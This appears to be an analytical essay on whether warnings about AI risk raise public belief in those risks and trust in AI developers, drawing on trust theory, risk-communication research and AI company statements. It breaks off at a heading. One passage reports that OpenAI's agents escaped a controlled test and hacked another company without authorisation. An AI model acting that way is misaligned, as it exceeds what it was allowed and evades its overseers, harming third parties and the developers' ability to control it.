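# Does informing the public about AI risks build trust in AI developers and belief in risk claims?

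## What "trust" and "information" mean in this question

AI risk communication is the effort to tell the public and lawmakers about harm that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or may cause. Academics, campaigners and journalists do some of it. So do AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. These companies are in the odd position of warning people about products they sell. Their warnings may change a listener's view of AI, of the company, or of both. People can be alarmed about AI without trusting the people who build it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Some observers attribute such reactions to what people know about AI, and others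 to whom they trust, as IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* does. Testing either explanation requires clearly defined terms.

### Who makes risk claims, and about what

A risk claim is a statement that AI causes or may cause a given harm. Many of these claims are about work. For example, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned in early 2026 that AI would cause an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market (Birnbaum, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*, 2026).

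Broader claims concern power and the institutions meant to contain it. In a long essay published in January 2026, Amodei argued that humanity will soon hold "almost unimaginable power" and that it is unclear whether our social and political systems are mature enough to use it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

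Claims about loss of control are about AI systems taking actions that nobody authorised. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company. Neither company knew at first, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*.

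The most extreme claims are about human extinction. The Straits Times also reported that Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Researchers outside the companies warn of extinction too, and Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known of them. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) took a survey item on extinction from the public debate that included his 2023 warnings.

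Claims about AI risk differ in how easily an ordinary listener can check them. A hacked company can confirm that someone broke in. Job losses will show up in statistics, though economists will argue about the cause. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction against a record of past cases, so a listener has to judge the argument or the person making it.

### The claim, the maker and the product

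Belief in a risk claim means thinking the claim is true, or likely enough to matter. Trust in developers means expecting AI companies to be competent, honest and concerned for the public's interest. Trust in AI systems means being willing to rely on an AI product's output or actions. A person can hold any combination of these attitudes. For example, someone may use a chatbot to correct her letters every day, think the company that makes it is greedy, and expect her brother to lose his job to AI.

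Poll questions that sound alike often concern different things, so a headline about "trust in AI" could refer to trust in AI systems or to judgements about their developers. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* summarises a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026 that covered both. When asked about AI systems, 21% of Americans said they could trust AI-generated information most of the time or almost always. The poll also asked about developers, and 5% thought that organisations representing their interests were leading AI development.

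Some researchers deliberately merge these attitudes into a single score. The trust index in *From tools to thieves* (2025) averages agreement with the statements that AI's output will be accurate, that AI will have a positive effect on most people, and that AI will be safe and secure to use. This is a reasonable measure of general confidence in AI but a poor one for this question, because a person who reads a warning and comes to doubt that AI is safe will score lower on "trust" by definition, even if her opinion of the company that warned her has improved. In the preprint *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) make the general point that trust in an AI system's competence, trust in technology companies, trust in regulators and trust in scientific experts are not interchangeable.

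Bullock and colleagues surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, with separate sets of questions on perceived risk, trust in AI companies and trust in AI systems. People who trusted the companies also tended to trust the systems, with a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who perceived more risk tended to trust both less, with correlations of about −0.39 for companies and −0.43 for systems. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. That share is about 45% for trust in companies and trust in systems, but only about 15% for perceived risk and trust in companies. The attitudes are therefore related, but one could change a good deal without the other changing.

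Even in this survey, trust in companies overlaps somewhat with belief in risk claims. One of the three questions behind the company-trust score was whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. Anyone who believes a warning about loss of control has to answer no. That answer lowers the company-trust score, even though the person may only be agreeing with what the companies themselves have been saying.

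### What trust consists of

The usual starting point is a theory of trust inside organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions because you expect them to do something that matters to you, whether or not you can monitor or control them. They attributed this willingness to a person's general readiness to trust others and to three qualities the person sees in the other party.

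Ability, or competence, is skill within a particular domain. For example, a company may be very good at training models but poor at securing them. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. It can be called "honesty" for short, but it is broader than that. Most people would not credit a firm with integrity if it pursued profit above all else, even if it did so openly and consistently. Benevolence, or concern for others, is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive.

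Mayer and colleagues held that the three qualities can vary separately and that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. This matters for warnings because the same announcement can improve how people see one quality and worsen how they see another. When OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test, a listener could reasonably think the company more honest for saying so and less competent for letting it happen. Whether overall trust then rises or falls depends on which quality the listener cares about more.

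A general question about trust hides these differences. In November 2026, a YouGov daily question asked, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" Two people can give the same low rating, one because she thinks the leaders are liars and the other because he thinks they are not competent enough for the job. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) explains that trust is an abstract construct that researchers can observe only through particular questions, and that survey results depend heavily on how those questions frame it.

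The theory needs some adapting to fit this subject. Mayer and colleagues had in mind two specific parties who deal with each other at work, where an employee can learn over time whether a manager means well. Most citizens never deal with an AI company's leadership, so they have to infer its motives from news reports and the company's products and statements.

### Four possible results of a warning

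Suppose a developer announces that its next model could help criminals break into computer networks. Belief in the risk can go up or down, and so can trust in the developer.

| | Trust in the developer rises | Trust in the developer falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief in the risk rises** | "The danger is real, and at least they told us." | "The danger is real, and they are building it anyway." |
| **Belief in the risk falls** | "They have obviously thought about this, so it will probably be fine." | "They are exaggerating to make the product sound powerful." |

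A listener may also not change their views at all, and if half an audience shifts one way and half shifts the other by the same amount, the average will look like no effect.

Published reactions to Amodei's January essay differed over his motives. In the newsletter post *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejected the familiar charge that he stokes fear to protect his market position, and described him as feeling obliged to say what he thinks is coming. Quartz read the essay partly as a "positioning statement". A reader can suspect Amodei of commercial calculation and still think he is right about the danger.

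"Does informing people build trust?" is at least two questions: whether information makes people believe the risk claim, and whether it makes them trust the developer more. A campaigner who wants stricter laws may care only about belief. A company that hopes candour will improve its reputation needs to know about trust, and evidence that its warning was persuasive does not show that people trust it more. If an outside researcher gives the warning instead, the developer gets no credit for candour and may still be blamed for the danger.

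More trust in developers and more belief in risk claims are good only if the developers deserve the trust and the claims are true. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should not assume more trust is better, and that people should trust an AI system only as much as it merits. They cite studies in which people relied too much on AI when making financial decisions or distinguishing enemy combatants from civilians. They are writing about AI systems, but the same reasoning applies to the companies that develop them. If a developer's safeguards are weak, an honest disclosure that lowers trust in the developer has succeeded. Everett and colleagues also warn that developers could use certification labels for "trustworthy" AI to win trust they have not earned, and that talk of trustworthy systems can distract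 from the responsibility of those who make them.

### Kinds of information

"Information" covers at least four things that might affect an audience quite differently. A general explanation tells people what AI is and how it works, for instance that a chatbot composes its answers by predicting likely next words. It need not mention any harm or any company. A warning makes a risk claim. In a disclosure, a company reports unfavourable facts about its own product or conduct, as OpenAI did about the escaped agents. Unlike a general explanation, a disclosure bears directly on the company's competence and honesty. In a persuasive message, the writer picks facts to support a chosen conclusion. Election campaigning is the obvious example. According to Birnbaum, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have put tens of millions of dollars into electing AI-friendly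 candidates and lobbying for light regulation.

In practice, the same text often combines several of these kinds of information. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He uses this explanation to support a warning that political institutions move too slowly for the technology, and he uses the warning to argue for new policy. An experimenter who gave people this essay and found that their opinions had changed would not know whether the explanation, the warning or the policy argument was responsible. For the same reason, a result about a neutral lesson on AI is weak evidence about the effects of corporate warnings, and vice versa.

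### What each kind of study can show

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts and then compare their answers. For example, a thousand people might read a developer's warning while another thousand read an article about gardening. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so if their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, the warning caused the difference. No other common design gives such direct evidence of cause. The weakness of survey experiments is that they are unlike ordinary life. Participants usually answer minutes after reading a text they did not choose, whereas outside the survey people skip articles, hear rebuttals and forget what they read.

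Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between perceived risk and trust in companies, meaning that people who saw more risk tended to trust the companies less. This is equally consistent with alarming information lowering trust and with people who already distrust the companies being more willing to believe that their products are dangerous. A third factor may also shape both attitudes. General optimism about science and technology is a plausible candidate, since Flanders and Nungsari found it to be the strongest predictor of a favourable view of AI among 40,960 people in 24 country samples. A single survey of any size cannot distinguish between these explanations.

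Comparing public opinion before and after an event has the advantage of studying real warnings that reach a real public, but other things that happen in the meantime can also change opinion. The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society went from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. Around that time, an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. Either event, both or neither may have affected opinion. The difference may also be due to chance, because the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and chance alone can shift such a figure by nearly three points in either direction in a random sample of that size. Asking identical questions over a long period would help, but Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in research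 on public opinion about AI.

Researchers can also measure how trust changes when an organisation changes its conduct. In *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, Mayer and Davis (1999) studied a workplace over nine months as it introduced an appraisal system that employees found more acceptable. Trust in top management rose, and changes in employees' views of the managers' ability, benevolence and integrity accounted for the increase. The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that the researchers did not assign people to conditions purely by chance, so it gives weaker evidence of causation than a randomised study would. But the employees were reacting to a change in how the organisation treated them, and an experiment that varies only the wording of a message cannot detect that kind of effect.

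## The knowledge account and the trust account of how people react to risk

Long before AI developers began to warn the public, nuclear engineers, plant breeders and vaccine makers had to explain risks to people who could not check those risks themselves. Fischhoff, who studies risk communication, writes that new industries keep discovering that they too have a risk problem. Each can then relearn the same lessons or start from what others have learned.

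Two rival explanations of public reactions came out of that experience. According to the knowledge account, people's reactions to a technology depend on how much they understand about it. According to the trust account, people who cannot check a risk themselves judge it by whether they trust those who manage and describe it.

### The knowledge account

Miller, Bauer and colleagues recall in *"The Public Understanding of Science" – a generation on* that British scientists felt under attack in the mid-1980s. The Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, decided it had to address public ignorance of science, and a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985) for it. The group told scientists they had a duty to communicate with the public, and expected a better informed public to make better decisions about matters such as nuclear waste,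 diet and vaccination.

The knowledge account is most persuasive in the group's discussion of risk. Some people demand that a nuclear power station be free of risk, which no power station can be. A 1 in 100,000 chance of deformity from the whooping-cough vaccine causes considerable concern, yet parents with a known genetic risk will often accept a 1 in 10 chance of having an abnormal child. The group also quoted an estimate by the epidemiologist Richard Peto that, of 1,000 young people who smoke regularly, one will be murdered, six will die in traffic accidents and 250 will die early from smoking. Someone who has never seen such figures may fear the wrong things, and seeing them could correct that.

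Critics later called this view the deficit model because it attributes public resistance to a lack of knowledge. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) describes the model as the belief that people would be much less sceptical of nuclear energy, microwave cooking and genetic science if they understood the science better. In this view, their judgements would then become more favourable and closer to those of experts.

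The label is a little inaccurate for the 1985 report. Bodmer's group wrote that wider understanding would not automatically produce consensus, and it listed beliefs about the power of large organisations among the possible reasons why people demand absolute safety. But the group thought that ignorance of comparative risks contributed greatly to this demand. By 2000, according to the Royal Society's 2026 review of the field, a House of Lords committee was criticising the deficit model for treating the public as a passive recipient of expert knowledge.

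Researchers can test the knowledge account. If it is right, people who know more about a technology should see it more as experts do. Teaching people the relevant facts should also bring their views closer to those of experts, whoever does the teaching, because the facts are the same. Groups that start with very different views should agree more as they learn.

In 1985 there was little evidence for any of this. An American survey from 1982 found that 90% of the people most interested in and knowledgeable about science thought its benefits had outweighed its harms, compared with 66% of the least interested. But the survey had sorted people by interest as well as knowledge, and people who are interested in science tend to approve of it, so the difference may not be due to knowledge. Bodmer's group noted that researchers had mostly measured attitudes and seldom understanding, and asked for studies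 of whether better understanding made any difference.

### How much of an attitude knowledge can explain

Allum and colleagues conducted the largest study of how knowledge of science relates to attitudes towards it. They collected 193 national survey samples from 40 countries, mostly from 1989 to 2004, and reanalysed the raw data in the same way for every survey. Each survey included a short quiz, with true-or-false items such as "Lasers work by focusing sound waves", and questions about attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good.

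For each combination of quiz and attitude, the researchers fitted this equation:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The standardised coefficient b₁ measures how much attitudes differ between people who differ in knowledge but are alike in gender, age and education. The weighted average of the researchers' 499 coefficients was 0.08, so a person who scores one standard deviation higher on the quiz than an otherwise similar person is, on average, 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable. Someone at the very top of the quiz, four standard deviations above someone at the very bottom, would be only about a third of a standard deviation more favourable.

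Squaring the regression coefficient of 0.08 gives 0.0064, so in an average survey, knowledge accounted for at most 0.64% of the variation in attitudes beyond what gender, age and education accounted for. This is an upper limit because the exact share is the squared coefficient multiplied by the fraction of the variation in knowledge that those three characteristics do not predict, and that fraction cannot exceed 1.

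The variances that Allum and colleagues report also imply that the true coefficients vary around the average of 0.08, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If they follow a bell curve, nearly a fifth are negative, meaning that better informed people are less favourable. Much of the variation depends on the topics of the quiz and the attitude questions. The table shows the sum of the terms in the researchers' full model for several combinations of topics.

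| Knowledge of | Attitude towards | Coefficient | Coefficient squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 | 1.8% |
| General science | Nuclear power | 0.12 | 1.3% |
| General science | GM food | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 | 0.5% |

General scientific knowledge is almost unrelated to attitudes to GM food, while knowledge of genes is somewhat related. This suggests that teaching people about a particular technology is more likely to affect their attitudes to it than a general science education. The survey questions help explain the negative figure for environmental science. One asked whether modern science will solve our environmental problems with little change to our way of life. A well-informed person has good grounds to disagree, and that answer would be scored as a less favourable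 attitude to science.

Defenders of the knowledge account can point out that the relationship, though weak, holds up when tested. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of zero, in case they had missed some surveys, the average coefficient fell to 0.05 but remained statistically significant. Differences between countries accounted for only about 10% of the variation in coefficients. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later found a positive link between knowledge of science and attitudes to it in all but one of 144 countries, whether they tested people's knowledge or asked people to rate their own.

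Short quizzes also measure knowledge crudely, which makes any real relationship with attitudes look weaker than it is. Suppose only 60% of the variation in quiz scores reflects real differences in knowledge, and the same goes for attitude scores. The true correlation would then be roughly 0.08 ÷ 0.6, or 0.13, which means knowledge would still account for less than 2% of the variation in attitudes.

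None of these surveys can show what happens when someone learns something new. People who like science may learn more about it as a result, and Allum and colleagues deliberately made no claim about cause. Although attitudes are only weakly linked to what people already know, one striking new fact could still have a strong effect on those attitudes. But the weak link does make it unlikely that ignorance of textbook science explains most of the public's resistance to new technology.

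### The sheep farmers of Cumbria

The best-known case for the trust account comes from farming. In May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Scientists and politicians dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government suddenly banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, with assurances that the ban would last about three weeks. It then extended the ban indefinitely, though over a smaller area. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers at length and described their reactions in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992).

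The scientists had assumed that caesium would behave as it does in alkaline clay, which binds it and keeps it out of plants. But the hill soil is acid peat, which leaves caesium free for roots to take up. Lambs ate the contaminated grass, and the caesium kept circulating between soil, plants and animals. The mistake became clear only over the next two years, and the farmers complained that the scientists never properly admitted it.

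The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about sheep. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, they spread it on plots of hillside and fenced sheep inside each plot. The farmers warned them that hill sheep roam open land and would lose condition behind a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, and later quietly abandoned the work for that reason.

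The Sellafield nuclear site, once named Windscale, is near the contaminated hills. A reactor there caught fire in 1957, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret. Many farmers now suspected that the caesium had come from Sellafield, not Chernobyl. The scientists responded by measuring the ratio between two radioactive forms of caesium, which indicates the age of the material because the two forms decay at different speeds. The ratio is about ten to one in a typical Sellafield sample, and it was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl.

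When Wynne's team asked sceptical farmers why they doubted this test, many of them talked about the 1957 fire. The interviewers did not at first recognise this as an answer. The farmers could not check isotope ratios, but they remembered how similar experts had treated them before, and they had just watched two confident predictions fail. The scientists later conceded that only about half of the caesium had come from Chernobyl. A farmers' union representative told the interviewers, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!"

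Wynne concluded that public reactions to risk depend on experience of the institutions in charge. He also argued that trust itself comes from people's relationships and sense of who they are. The farmers thought of themselves as specialists and resented outsiders who disregarded their expertise. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questioned whether talk of defending social identities adds much to the explanation. The farmers had been misinformed and knew it, which can explain most of what happened without reference to identity.

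That simpler reading suggests that the two accounts are less opposed than they seem. The farmers knew little about radioactive caesium, but they knew a great deal about the experts advising them and based their distrust on those experts' record. The knowledge account is about a different kind of knowledge, an understanding of the hazard itself. Likewise, a lesson on how AI works doesn't tell people about a company's record.

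The Cumbrian interviews record people's reasons in detail, but only in one small community with an unusual history beside a nuclear plant. They show that past conduct can outweigh a technical argument, but not how often it does.

### Trust as a substitute for knowledge

If the trust account is right, a message's effect should depend on who delivers it. People's opinion of the institutions in charge of a hazard should predict how dangerous they think it is, and explaining the science should have little effect on people who think badly of those institutions.

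Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, proposed a further condition, that people rely on trust only when they lack knowledge of their own. For example, someone who has cycled to work for ten years does not need an official to tell her how dangerous cycling is. To judge whether a nuclear waste store will leak, however, she has little choice but to consider who runs it.

To test the idea, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 91 American students about the risks and benefits of various hazards and about their trust in the authorities responsible. Trust correlated with judgements of risk and benefit when the students knew little about a hazard, but the researchers found no such correlation when the students knew more. The pattern fits the theory well, but the sample was small. With 91 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be distinguishable from chance, so the researchers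 could have missed a weak one for the familiar hazards. Students at a single university may also differ from the wider public.

Trust is not always equally useful for judging a risk. In a later review, *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2019) noted that other researchers have often questioned the importance of trust, and argued that its form matters as well as its strength. For example, a villager's confidence in a power company's engineers will not help her much in deciding whether to believe its managers when they say there has been no leak.

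GM food and vaccines are the usual modern examples of the trust account. An IPS Journal article argues that trust in a technology does not simply follow scientific literacy, because most people cannot evaluate a trial's design. It reports that the share of Americans who believed GM food was safe fell from 37% in 2014 to 27% in 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey thought it safe. The share who considered vaccination "extremely important" fell from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024. The article attributes the decline in vaccine confidence mainly to a loss of trust in institutions and sources of information, and describes vaccine sceptics who think drug companies put profit before safety and hide side effects.

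These figures count against a simple version of the knowledge account, since expert support for GM food did not persuade the public. They are weaker evidence for the trust account. Confidence could also have fallen over twenty years because of false information about the products, which a defender of the knowledge account would call a failure of knowledge. Experiments on vaccine disclosure can provide better evidence because they separate what people learn from whom they learn it.

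People trust scientists differently depending on who employs them. In the British survey that the Royal Society cites in its 2026 review, 87% of people trusted scientists who work for universities, and fewer trusted scientists in industry or government. A toxicologist may know the same science whoever employs her, so the difference suggests that people consider whose interests she serves. It also suggests that people may not find the same warning equally believable from an AI company and from a university.

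### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argues that conflicts over hazards are a side effect of participatory democracy rather than a result of public ignorance or irrationality, and that powerful technological and social changes amplify these conflicts by systematically destroying trust. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) describes Slovic's research on nuclear energy, which found that bad events affected people's reported trust much more than good events did. The idea that trust is easier to lose than to gain is called the asymmetry principle.

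The asymmetry has several plausible causes. A radiation leak is an event that makes the news, while a year of safe operation gives the news nothing to report. One leak also shows that a safety system can fail, but no number of years without a leak proves that it can't. Distrust can also persist because someone who thinks a company lies will disregard its good news and avoid dealing with it, so she is unlikely to come across evidence that would change her mind.

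Poortinga and Pidgeon discuss the asymmetry principle as part of a debate about whether trust is fragile or enduring. People can interpret almost any event as support for opinions they already hold firmly. A supporter of nuclear power might take a minor leak as proof that the alarms work, while an opponent might take it as a sign of worse to come. Researchers have tested the asymmetry less often than its fame suggests. The results generally support it, but the effect depends partly on how specific the information is and how dangerous people already think the hazard is.

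Slovic's evidence suggests that when a company discloses an accident, the bad news will outweigh any credit it gets for candour. A single candid statement is also a weak basis for rebuilding trust.

### Whether trust is a cause or a consequence

Most of the evidence for the trust account is correlational. People who trust those in charge of a technology tend to think it less risky and to accept it more readily. This doesn't show that trust makes them accept it, since someone who already likes GM food may trust its regulators because they allow it.

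Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005) compared these possibilities in *Trust in risk regulation*, using three datasets on the British public's views of GM food. They called one the causal chain account and the other the associationist view. Each can be drawn as a diagram in which an arrow means "influences".

- Causal chain: trust in regulators → perceived risks and benefits → acceptance of GM food.
- Associationist: trust in regulators ← acceptance of GM food → perceived risks and benefits.

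In the causal chain model, if a person trusts the regulators, she believes that GM food has small risks and real benefits, and so she accepts it. In the associationist model, she starts with a general feeling for or against GM food. Her answers about the risks and about the regulators match because she bases both on that feeling.

A single correlation is not enough to tell which diagram is correct. Bullock and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between perceived risk from AI and trust in AI companies, but a general attitude toward AI could produce this by itself. If a general liking for AI correlated at 0.65 with trust in the companies and at −0.60 with perceived risk, and nothing else linked trust and perceived risk, the correlation between them would be 0.65 × −0.60 = −0.39.

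Researchers can better distinguish the two views by measuring trust, perceived risks and benefits, and acceptance of GM food together. If the causal chain is correct, people who see the same risks and benefits should be equally willing to accept GM food, however much they trust the regulators. If the associationist view is correct, people who trust the regulators more should see no less risk than others who are equally willing to accept GM food. Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that trust was better understood as an expression of people's acceptance of GM food than as a cause of it.

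This result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to make a technology acceptable by first building trust in its regulators, but the trust account could still be true. In a third diagram, trust shapes a person's general attitude, which in turn shapes how much risk she sees. This diagram implies the same statistical pattern as the associationist one, because in both the general attitude stands between trust and perceived risk, so researchers can't distinguish them with a survey taken at one time.

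The associationist view offers another explanation for Siegrist and Cvetkovich's finding. Students who knew little about a hazard may have had only a vague feeling about it and based every answer on that feeling, while students who knew more could use their knowledge to answer the questions about risk. Trust and perceived risk would then be correlated only for unfamiliar hazards, as the researchers found, even if trust had no influence on perceived risk.

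Researchers can distinguish between the possibilities by changing one attitude and measuring the other. For example, they could give some participants evidence that a regulator is honest, without telling them anything about the hazard, and see whether they then judge the hazard to be smaller.

### When knowledge drives people apart

Neither account easily explains a finding about climate change. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, compared people's science literacy and technical reasoning with their concern about the climate. The most capable people disagreed most sharply along cultural lines, broadly between those who value equality and collective action and those who value hierarchy and individual enterprise. They were not the most worried, although they should have been if ignorance caused the public's lack of concern.

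Kahan and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between two interests that each person has. Everyone benefits if society uses the best available science. But one person's belief about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate, while it may greatly affect her standing with friends and family. So it makes sense for her to believe what the people around her believe, and if she is good with numbers, she is better at finding arguments for that belief.

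This result suggests that the small average correlation reported by Allum and colleagues may combine larger correlations that run in opposite directions. Suppose that the correlation between knowledge and attitude is 0.30 in one half of a population and −0.14 in the other. If the halves are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole population will be 0.08. A researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that knowledge hardly matters, even though it is related to attitude in both halves. Allum and colleagues cite a 1992 British study by Martin and Tait in which high knowledge went with both very positive and very negative attitudes to agricultural biotechnology.

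The climate finding partly supports the trust account, because it means that people's reactions depend on whose side a claim seems to be on. But this is mostly trust in one's own group, and it need not involve any opinion of the company or agency that manages the hazard. The study also measured people at only one point in time, so it shows that people with higher science literacy were more divided, not that teaching people science divides them. In addition, a test of general science literacy does not measure what someone knows about the climate.

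Kahan said in *Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012) that more information could help, provided that no group felt that accepting the evidence was "akin to betrayal of their cultural group". Information about AI may therefore still bring people closer together while concern about the technology is not attached to one political party, but it could drive them further apart once it is.

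### Predictions about AI risk

The older literature mostly concerns technologies that experts and companies defended against a worried public. Moving closer to expert opinion therefore meant becoming more favourable to the technology, and under the deficit model, knowledge could be expected to do both. With AI, some experts and companies are themselves warning about the risks, so if knowledge moves people towards those experts' views, it should make them more worried. AI experts also disagree about the most extreme claims, so it is not obvious what a well-informed person should believe.

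Trust also works differently with AI. A resident who trusts the operator of a nuclear plant believes its assurances and sees less risk. Someone who trusts an AI developer has reason to believe its warnings and see more risk, but she may also trust the developer to deal with the danger, which would make her less worried. Studies that ask only "How concerned are you?" will mix these reactions together.

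The table lists what each account predicts will happen if people learn more about AI risk. It separates the associationist view and the cultural explanation from the trust account because they imply different results. Later sections describe surveys and experiments on AI that test several of these predictions.

| Explanation | Belief in the risk claim | Trust in developers | Evidence that would count against it |
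|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge account | Moves towards expert opinion, whoever gives the information. It rises where experts agree that the risk is real. | Rises if distrust came from ignorance. It falls if the facts show that safeguards are poor. | The same facts persuade people from one speaker and not from another. |
| Trust account | Rises among people who trust the speaker and changes little among those who do not. | Depends on what the information reveals about the developer's conduct. Bad news lowers it more than good news raises it. | People believe a warning equally whether or not they trust its source. |
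| Associationist view | Rises if the information makes people like AI less, and otherwise changes little. | Falls as belief in the risk rises, because both follow from the general attitude to AI. | A message raises belief in the risk and trust in the developer together. |
| Cultural explanation | Rises in some groups and falls in others if AI has become a partisan issue. The average may hardly change. | Divides along the same lines if people associate the developers with one side. | Opposing groups move closer together as they learn more, even on a partisan issue. |

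## What a listener can infer when a company warns about its own product

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the AI model Claude Mythos Preview but declined to put it on general sale. The company claimed that the model was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare, and it gave access only to selected partners through Project Glasswing. The independent developer Willison (2026) took the company's side in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, called the release "fear-based marketing". According to the trust account, people react differently to such a warning because they have different opinions of Anthropic. But a listener with no settled opinion of the company has to work out what to infer from the warning itself.

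### Danger as advertising

On a podcast, Altman compared Anthropic to someone who says he has built a bomb and was about to drop it on you, then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million, but only if he picks you as a customer (HotNews.ro, *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe*). Altman also granted that some safety concerns are legitimate and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently.

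He competes with Anthropic, so he has a reason to belittle its launches. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to it, as Fast Company Middle East's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping* points out. OpenAI may have found that the danger was real, or it may have noticed that restricting access to a product helps sell it.

Other sceptics had no competing product. InfoQ (2026) cites a Reddit thread whose commenters wondered whether Mythos was hype and recalled GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019 and at first withheld on safety grounds. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, and people who remember that may discount similar announcements. The technology writer Om (2026), in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, objected to the name Mythos because a myth is a story that people receive without verifying it.

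That complaint is only partly fair. Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, its first for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also claimed that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system, and the makers of that software can check whether the flaws exist. But most outsiders could not test Mythos, so they could not tell whether a weaker model would have found the same flaws.

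*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that a warning can be alarmist and advertising at once. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at enormous valuations, and investors will pay most for the most powerful technology. Serazio suggests that a system powerful enough to wipe out civilisation would also seem able to handle routine office work. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it. If he is right, a listener can't conclude that a warning is insincere just because it is good for business.

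### A bid for favourable rules

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House's "AI czar", suspected a different motive. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. A large company could gain from a rule that appears to restrain it. For example, if a law requires every developer to run safety tests that cost $20 million, Anthropic can pay for them out of its revenue, while a start-up with ten employees may have to close.

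Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. According to 404 Media, Clark had described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and urged AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns. In The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark calls the attack "perplexing" and adds that Anthropic agrees with the administration in many areas. Amodei's reply, which Market Briefs quotes, included a commitment to "speaking honestly about risks and benefits". These replies are weak evidence against the accusation, since a company that was seeking favourable rules would say much the same.

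The consequences for Anthropic are more informative. Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, described months of growing frustration with the company. Offending the administration is an unlikely way to win favours from it, although Sacks's complaint was mainly about state laws, from which Anthropic might still have hoped to benefit. The hostility also does not prove that Anthropic had no strategy, since a strategy could have failed.

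Frightened voters are a further problem for the capture theory because they may ask for a ban that includes the largest companies. Several AI chief executives privately fear a "ban AI" movement before the 2028 election, according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*. Sacks himself complained that such executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public".

### The case for sincerity

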